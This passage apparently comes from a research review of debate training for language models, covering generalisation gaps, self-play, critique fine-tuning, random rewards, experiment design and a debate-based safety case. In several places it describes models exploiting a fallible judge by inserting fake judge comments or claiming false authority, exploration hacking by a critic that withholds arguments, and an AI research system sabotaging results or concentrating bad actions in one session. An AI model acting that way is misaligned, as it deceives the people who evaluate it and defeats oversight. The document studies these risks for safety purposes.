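The difference between answer-correctness and persuasion-only training grew when the group trained on a random 20% of the training problems. With this smaller set, the answer-correctness reward rose faster in training but ended up lower on validation, a sign that the model was overfitting. Persuasion-only training showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, and its validation accuracy was also lower. The group plotted these results but didn't state the size of the gaps or discuss how debate performed with the smaller set.

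They conclude that learning to convince a judge, or to exploit it, generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems. They explain that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. In their persuasion-only runs, for example, the proposer learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. Such a comment can go into a solution about triangles as easily as into one about probability. But learning to count the orders in which a secretary can type letters helps with only a few other problems.

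The group call this an intuitive explanation and say that they don't understand why the gap is larger for answer-correctness training. One possible cause is simpler. An answer key turns accuracy directly into reward, so if a model solves 90% of the training problems and 75% of the new ones, the gap in reward is 15 points. A judge makes mistakes on both sets, which shrinks the gap:

gap in reward = gap in accuracy × (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

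This formula assumes that the judge accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers on both sets. If it accepts 93% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a 15-point gap in accuracy produces an 8-point gap in reward. If it accepts 99% and 88%, the gap in reward is less than 2 points. The second case fits the group's explanation, because the judge has started to accept wrong answers to new problems as well. But the first case can arise without exploitation if the judge is sometimes wrong. Comparing the gaps in answer accuracy would avoid this problem.

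A large gap also doesn't mean poor results. On the full dataset, the answer-correctness run had the largest gap in reward, yet at its peak it solved more of the validation problems than persuasion-only training did. Choosing the method with the smaller gap would have meant choosing the model that solved fewer new problems.

### Telling general reasoning from general exploitation

The table shows three invented models that started from the same point and earned the same average reward on their training questions. In every row, the judge accepts 90% of right answers. The last two columns cover new questions.

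| Invented model | Reward: training / new | Answer accuracy: training / new | Wrong answers accepted | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 / 0.70 | 60% / 60% | 40% | 0.53 |
| Learned to reason | 0.80 / 0.80 | 80% / 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Learned to fool the judge | 0.80 / 0.80 | 60% / 60% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Memorised training answers | 0.80 / 0.70 | 80% / 60% | 40% | 0.53 |

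Only the model that memorised answers has a reward gap. The gap is zero for the model that learned to reason and also for the one that learned to fool the judge, even though the judge-fooling model solves no more problems than it did before training. The gap in answer accuracy is also zero for both. They differ in their accuracy on new questions, which rises from 60% to 80% for the reasoning model and stays at 60% for the judge-fooling one.

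The judge's reliability provides a second check. Its coefficient falls from 0.53 to 0.31 for the model that fools the judge, while the slight dip for the model that reasons comes only from right answers becoming more common. Both checks require known answers, so on a task without an answer key, developers can see that the reward carries over to new questions but not which kind of learning produced it.

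Debate training also had a small reward gap in the runs by Kenton's group. That gap is less likely to come from exploitation than the gap under persuasion-only training, because answer accuracy and the judge's reliability did not decline under debate.

Kenton and colleagues warn that even a few questions on which a model can exploit the judge might have an outsized effect, if the exploit works everywhere. Suppose a developer uses an answer key for 95% of the training questions and a judge for the other 5%. Claiming false authority earns no reward on the answer-key questions, but the model could learn to do it on the judged ones and carry it over to any question that a judge later scores. Kenton and colleagues haven't tested such a mixture. The habit might also fail with another judge, as some of what Arnesen's consultants learned apparently did.

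### Learning to reason from games

Removing the judge helps show whether competition itself teaches reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models to play three two-player games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with only three cards. One model played both sides and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no other reward during the game.

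The researchers then gave the models eight sets of ordinary test questions, mostly in mathematics but also in science and other academic subjects. The models had practised only the games, and they answered these questions without an opponent. Unlike the debate experiments on mathematics, this experiment tests whether the gains carry over both to other subjects and to plain answering. The table gives average scores. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

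| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The models that gained the most, 8 to 10.5 points, were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. The Llama model, which had already been trained to do so, gained 2 points. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gained 1.4.

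A base model may know how to solve a problem but fail to work through it or to give a usable answer. Self-play could fix that without teaching much new reasoning. Results from the games suggest that this explains part of the improvement. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of the time and the self-play model 59.5%, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without self-play. In a dice game that wasn't part of the training, the base model won 0.2% of its games and the instruction-tuned model 97.6%.

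Trouble with the format probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On two of the tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), the researchers gave the 4B base model a few examples first, which should have reduced that trouble. The model trained with self-play still scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher.

Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits that are also useful in mathematics. A poker player holding the lowest card can compare two cases, folding and losing one chip or calling and losing two. A model solving an equation with an unknown exponent can likewise check 0, 1, 2 and so on. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, this kind of case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values, which is central to poker, appeared in 78% of the games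 and 28% of the solutions. But working through cases is a standard method in mathematics, so the similar percentages for case analysis don't show that the habit came from the games.

Training against a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, improved the test scores less than self-play did, and training against random moves made performance collapse. The win rate of the model trained against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as learning to exploit that opponent. But a model that was improving in general would also win more often, so the smaller gain on the test questions is stronger evidence for their interpretation. The results give some support to the view that a critic should learn along with the proposer.

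Self-play also needed an adjustment that matters for any game in which one model plays both roles. Moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so a win says less about good play when the model moved first. Liu and colleagues kept a running average reward b for each role in each game and subtracted it from the result R:

A = R − b

If the first player averages 0.3, a win when playing first has an advantage of 0.7 and a loss has an advantage of −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning before its moves, and its average on the test questions fell from 44% to 40%.

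The rules decide who wins these games, and the model can't argue for a different result. A bluff in poker may fool the opponent, but it doesn't change how the hand is scored, and the opponent can learn to expect it. In debate training, a bluff can fool the judge who awards the points, and the judge doesn't learn. *SPIRAL* therefore supports the idea that competition can improve reasoning when rules determine the winner, but it doesn't show that competing for a fallible judge's vote would have the same effect.

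### Learning to answer by learning to criticise

Debate might improve a model's answers by giving it practice in criticism, and researchers can test this without holding a debate. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) collected 50,000 questions with answers of uneven quality and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. They trained models to reproduce the critique when given the question and the answer, then tested them on answering new questions rather than writing critiques.

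The table compares average scores on six mathematics tests with those from the best of three versions of ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers.

| Model | Before training | Best result from imitating answers | After learning to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

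Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 57.1 after learning to imitate GPT-4o's critiques and 50.4 after learning to imitate GPT-4o's own answers to the questions, so GPT-4o's knowledge doesn't fully explain the result. The length of the critiques doesn't explain it either, because the model still scored 55.2 when trained only on shorter ones. It scored 52.0 with critiques from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini.

The method also compared well with training a model to answer correctly. On five mathematics tests, the Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 50.2 after critique training. SimpleRL, an open project that copied DeepSeek-R1's approach, reached 48.9 with reinforcement learning alone and 50.9 when imitation came first. Critique training took 8 GPU-hours and SimpleRL's took 1,152, although the 8 hours don't include GPT-4o's work writing the critiques. Some of the tests are small, and one has only 30 questions, so a single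 extra right answer raises its score by more than 3 points.

The Qwen2.5-Math model also improved outside mathematics, from 31.0 to 39.4 on GPQA and from 39.3 to 47.5 on MMLU-Pro. This is weaker evidence of transfer to new subjects than the results from games, because about a third of the training questions were from outside mathematics, including physics, chemistry and business.

The model learned to write critiques by copying a stronger model, GPT-4o, with no reward and no judge to convince. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques by hand and found errors in about 20%. The model could copy those errors, but training didn't reward it for them, whereas a critic in debate training can look for the mistakes its judge tends to make and be rewarded repeatedly for exploiting them. The self-verification experiments mentioned earlier did use rewards, but they used known answers to check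 each verdict.

Better answers also didn't come with reliable criticism. When Wang and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own answers, it consistently did worse than when it answered directly. It missed errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong. Debate training would reward those false objections whenever the judge believed them.

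## What would an experiment have to show to establish transfer?

The models that Wang's group trained on critiques gave better answers but remained poor critics of their own work. Anyone who had tested only one of these skills would have misjudged what the training did. To establish transfer, researchers would have to train copies of one model in different ways and give every copy the same tests.

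### Four versions of one model, five tests

The table shows which combinations of training and test existing studies have measured.

| Training | Plain answering | Classifying answers | Locating errors | Explaining to an unfamiliar judge | Debating an unfamiliar opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Answer-correctness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
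| Persuasion-only | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Debate | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

For plain answering, the model sees only the question. For classifying, every version judges whether the same solutions, written by another model, are right. For locating errors, the model names the first wrong step in solutions where researchers already know it, with some correct solutions mixed in to reveal false alarms. Researchers can test explaining separately from solving by supplying an answer and asking the model to justify it to a judge that took no part in training. They should supply wrong answers too, since a model that makes everything sound convincing doesn't help a judge. For debating, the model faces a fixed set of opponents it never met in training, and researchers count its wins on the right and wrong sides separately.

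Of the three kinds of training, answer-correctness training has been tested on the most abilities. The self-verification experiments tested how well models trained this way classify answers, and Kirchner's and Yu's groups tested whether readers could follow the models' reasoning. But it is still unknown whether this training helps a model find errors in someone else's work or beat an opponent.

The debate row has more gaps than one would expect from the number of debate studies. Kenton and colleagues measured answers only with a prompt that mentions a judge and an opponent. In their cross-play test, each player faced opponents from points in training no more than 5% of the run away from its own. Arnesen's debaters faced copies of themselves or the version they started from. Arnesen's group tried a new judge, but with assigned sides and a text that the judge couldn't see. The B-judge critic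 doesn't fill the classifying cell, because it learned from true labels, which debate training doesn't use.

Most of the entries also come from different models, so subtracting one row from another would mean little. Even two models with the same score can respond very differently to training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of the language model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Two of the copies solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same answer-correctness training, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

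### A transfer ratio

Let U be the untrained model's accuracy in plain answering, C its accuracy after answer-correctness training, and D its accuracy after debate training. The transfer ratio is

T = (D − U) / (C − U)

A ratio of 0 means debate training did not improve the model's answers, and a ratio of 1 means it improved them as much as training with an answer key did. The gap-recovered figure of 45% for the runs by Kenton and colleagues is a different quantity, because it is measured from the accuracy that persuasion-only training reached. Two invented experiments show how much the two measures can differ.

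| Invented results | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 60% |
| Persuasion-only | 66% | 48% |
| Debate | 69% | 60% |
| Answer-correctness | 72% | 72% |
| Transfer ratio | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0/12 = 0 |
| Gap recovered | 3/6 = 50% | 12/24 = 50% |

In experiment 2, debate training taught the model nothing about answering questions. It recovered the same share of the gap as in experiment 1, but only by avoiding the damage that persuasion-only training did. This is useful to a developer who has to rely on a judge, but it isn't transfer.

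The 2026 runs allow a rough estimate of the transfer ratio. Kenton and colleagues report that the judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself and that the model they trained started slightly below that. If it started at 66%, debate training raised its accuracy by 8.7 points and answer-correctness training raised it by 11.3, a ratio of 0.77 (0.80 if it started at 64%). Persuasion-only training raised it by 6.6 points, so about three-quarters of debate's gain didn't need an opponent. These gains are calculated from peak accuracies under the debate prompt, so they don't show what the ratio would be for plain questions.

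The ratio is unreliable when training the model to answer correctly adds only a point or two, because the denominator is then small. Researchers should therefore publish both gains along with the ratio.

The same calculation works in the other direction. Suppose the untrained model wins 40% of its debates against the panel when it defends right answers, debate training raises this to 60%, and answer-correctness training raises it to 45%. Answer-correctness training then produces a quarter of the gain that debate training does (5/20). Together with a ratio of 0.75 for answering, this would mean that skills transfer much better from debate to answering than the reverse.

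### What each control rules out

Debate training generates critiques as well as solutions and gives the judge more to read, so it may use more computation than persuasion-only training over the same number of steps. It also trains the proposer on fewer solutions, because part of each batch goes to the critic. Debate could therefore do better because of the extra computation, or worse because the proposer trained on fewer solutions. No single adjustment removes both problems, so researchers should compare the methods once at an equal number of generated tokens and once at an equal number of solutions used to train the proposer.

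Some studies have already matched resources this way. Arcadia Alignment let a lone proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate transcript contained. When Kenton and colleagues tested a judge that compared two solutions, they gave the ordinary baseline seven votes per solution instead of eight, so that both methods used the same number of judgments.

A run with a static critic helps researchers tell whether a gain came from competition or whether any reasonable objection would have produced it. The evidence on this question is divided, as the results from Arcadia and Kenton's group show. The static critic should be a frozen copy of the starting model, so that it begins with the same knowledge as the critic that learns. If the static critic is weaker, researchers might conclude that a critic has to learn when it only has to be competent.

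When the proposer and critic share weights, a gain could come from practice in criticism rather than from a better reward. If the gain remains when they have separate weights, that practice can't be its only source.

The experiment needs new judges because a proposer that has only learned what persuades one judge can look as if it has learned to explain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data, so an explanation might persuade this judge for reasons that wouldn't apply to a person. The new judges should include people and models from other developers. Researchers should also report how often each judge accepts wrong answers, since a higher acceptance rate alone could mean that the model has learned a trick that works on everyone.

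Researchers who compare a plain prompt with a debate prompt, which mentions an opponent, have to test the untrained model on both. Suppose the untrained model scores 60% with the plain prompt and 63% with the debate prompt, while the debate-trained model scores 61% and 69%. Comparing the debate-trained model's 69% with the untrained model's 60% would give a gain of nine points, but the gain with the plain prompt is only one point. If answer-correctness training raises the plain-prompt score to 72%, a gain of twelve points, the transfer ratio is 1/12, or about 0.08.

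### Would random rewards do the same?

A model can improve during reinforcement learning even when its rewards are unrelated to its answers. In 2025, Shao and others trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on newer problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

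This is surprising because a random reward gives both right and wrong responses an expected advantage of zero, so the updates should roughly cancel. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao's group suspects that clipping, the part of GRPO that limits the size of each update, favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code.

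*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives contamination as the explanation, meaning the model had seen the test problems in its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model did so in 3.8%. On newly generated calculation problems, the Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains or none, and the model's performance collapsed when the researchers inverted the rewards.

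*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family gain too. It attributes the gains to strong models writing few wrong responses, so that random rewards seldom reinforce one. It also reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, which could raise a score even if the model learned no mathematics. For example, a model that answers a question correctly in six attempts out of ten scores 60% on it, but would score 100% if training made it always give its most common answer.

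Mao and colleagues tested these explanations on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. Near the end of OLMo-2's main training, its accuracy was 2.5%. Correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. Shortly afterwards, when OLMo-2 had begun training on a more selective mixture of texts, its accuracy was 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average. Since the model couldn't have memorised these problems, contamination can't explain every gain from random rewards.

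The runs behind the average varied widely. Four of the eight runs in the later test reached 59% to 77.5% and accounted for the gain. Across 12 copies from this later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three copies.

In another test, the team trained the earlier and later copies on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6 with one set of responses, and they gained 13.7 and 2.9 with the other. Both copies learned from the same number of lucky wrong responses, so the model-strength explanation can't account for the difference. Something about the later copy made it more responsive to training.

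### Adding ability or drawing it out

These results are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing abilities more reliably. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so gains from them favour the second view. Mao and colleagues think training can help a model use scattered knowledge, but they also say the model may only have found a better way to choose its words.

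Correct rewards may do more than bring out abilities a model already has. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the Qwen model trained with correct rewards did better on the new calculation problems than its Max@16 score before training, which credits a model with the best of 16 attempts. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the model lacked the ability before training. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem would succeed at least once in 16 attempts only about 28% of the time, but almost certainly in 1,000.

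If both kinds of training only draw out existing skill, a transfer ratio near 1 would show that debate training does this as well as training with an answer key, not that arguing taught the model any mathematics. To test whether debate training teaches new skill, researchers could give the model hundreds of attempts at each problem before training, then check whether the debate-trained model finds solutions that none of those attempts found.

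They could also add a fifth row to the design, for a model trained with random rewards. For debate, the best way is to shuffle the judge's scores among the responses to each question. This keeps the average and spread of the rewards but removes their connection to the quality of the response. If this training raised accuracy by 5 points in experiment 1, subtracting those points would leave gains of 4 points for debate and 7 for answer-correctness training, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.57.

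The random-reward run should use the same prompt as the debate run, since the prompt can affect the result even when the questions are meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, no run scored above 23%.

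Kenton and colleagues report no control run with random rewards. This control would be especially useful for the experiment by Wells's group, which trained a Qwen model on problems from the MATH dataset, because the largest published gains from random rewards came from an earlier Qwen model on the same kind of problems. Some of the improvement from all four of the group's methods may therefore not have depended on the reward.

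### How many questions and how many runs?

Debate's advantage over persuasion-only training in the 2026 runs was about two points, with accuracies near 74%. Suppose researchers test two models on separate sets of questions and want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of questions each model needs is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

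where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the difference between them. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For accuracies of 73% and 75%, the formula gives about 7,500 questions per model. Detecting a one-point difference would take about four times as many. The questions have to be independent, so 7,500 attempts at a few hundred questions wouldn't be enough.

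Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better, so only the questions on which they disagree matter. If s is the share of such questions, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

| Share of questions on which the models disagree | Questions needed for a two-point difference |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 2,000 |
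| 20% | About 3,900 |
| 38.5% (results unrelated) | About 7,500 |

Two versions of one model will usually find the same questions hard, so a few thousand questions may be enough to detect a difference between them. Elasky and colleagues made this kind of paired comparison on 976 programming problems. To detect a two-point effect on macro-F1 in the two pairings where debate didn't help, they would have needed roughly 2,700 and 5,200 problems.

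An experiment would need several training runs of each method, even if it tested each model on many questions. A large test measures one trained model precisely, but another run of the same method might produce a better or worse model. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need five or six runs of each method to detect a two-point difference reliably. With a standard deviation of two points, they would need about 17. The main comparison by Kenton and colleagues had at most four runs of each method.

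The experiment needn't be prohibitively expensive with smaller models. Wells's group estimated about $3,000 for 12 runs, or $250 a run. At that rate, six runs of each of the three main methods and the three variants (static critic, separate weights and random rewards) would cost about $9,000, before paying human judges.

### What a safety case needs besides accuracy

A developer who wanted to rely on debate training for safety would need more evidence than this design provides. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes what that would involve. It outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The example is a system that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results.

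Accuracy is central if honesty means giving correct answers, but a high test score doesn't show that training has found the best strategies for both players. A model might avoid certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, a problem called exploration hacking. For example, a critic might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it.

One suggested check is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. The cross-play test by Kenton and colleagues is weaker because it used only critics from nearby points in the same training run. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

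The case also needs the error rate to stay low while the system is in use. In the plan from Buhl's group, developers keep using debates to check every answer and action, and keep retraining the model on the results, so the plan doesn't assume that a model stays honest once its opponent is gone. A research paper written by the system has to pass several debates before anyone uses it. Irving's and Kenton's groups would instead keep the proposer's answer and drop the critic.

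Finally, the remaining errors must not add up to serious harm. Suppose a system takes 200 actions in one session, and sabotage would require ten bad ones. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, ten or more bad actions will occur in about one session in 25,000. At a 5% chance, this happens in more than half of sessions. But a system trying to cause harm wouldn't spread its errors at random. With an average error rate of 1%, it could make no errors in four sessions out of five and take ten bad actions in the fifth. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose isolating the sessions from one another and resetting the system between them.

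When a single error could be disastrous, retraining would come too late, so developers would need evidence that the model stays honest without an opponent. The plain-answering test is a start, especially if researchers compare accuracy when a critic is present, when the prompt only says there will be one, and when nothing suggests that anyone will check. Equal accuracy in all three conditions would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the model might detect that it was being tested.

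### Tasks without checkable answers

Researchers can't calculate the transfer ratio on a task with no answer key, because they can't train a model on answer correctness for comparison. They need tasks that resemble open-ended work but have answers they can hide from the judge and leave out of the training reward.

Elasky and colleagues mention experiments with a hidden confounding factor and proposals that rest on an unstated causal assumption. To test for transfer, researchers could insert such flaws into sound proposals, train models with debate, and check whether the models find the flaws and avoid similar ones in their own proposals. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the test should also include proposals that failed for reasons discovered later.

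Experts can also supply the missing answers. In a method called sandwiching, which Bowman and others formalised in 2022, people with less expertise use a model's help to try to match experts' judgments. For debate training, the less expert people would set the reward, and the experts would grade the final answers without seeing the debates.

A third test comes from the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which treats debate as a shortcut for an impossibly long process in which human judges would examine every argument and counterargument. For a small question, the long process is feasible. If each claim rests on three subclaims and the argument goes down four levels, there are only 81 claims at the bottom. Researchers could have people judge all of them and check how often a debate that follows a single path reaches the same conclusion. Agreement would show that the shortcut works on small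 questions, though not that the long process finds the truth.

Some right answers may be impossible to defend step by step. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste, which people acquire by seeing many cases and may struggle to put into words. Debate training could teach a model to abandon a sound hunch for a worse answer that is easier to argue for. To detect this, an experiment should include some test questions that experts answer reliably but can't fully explain.
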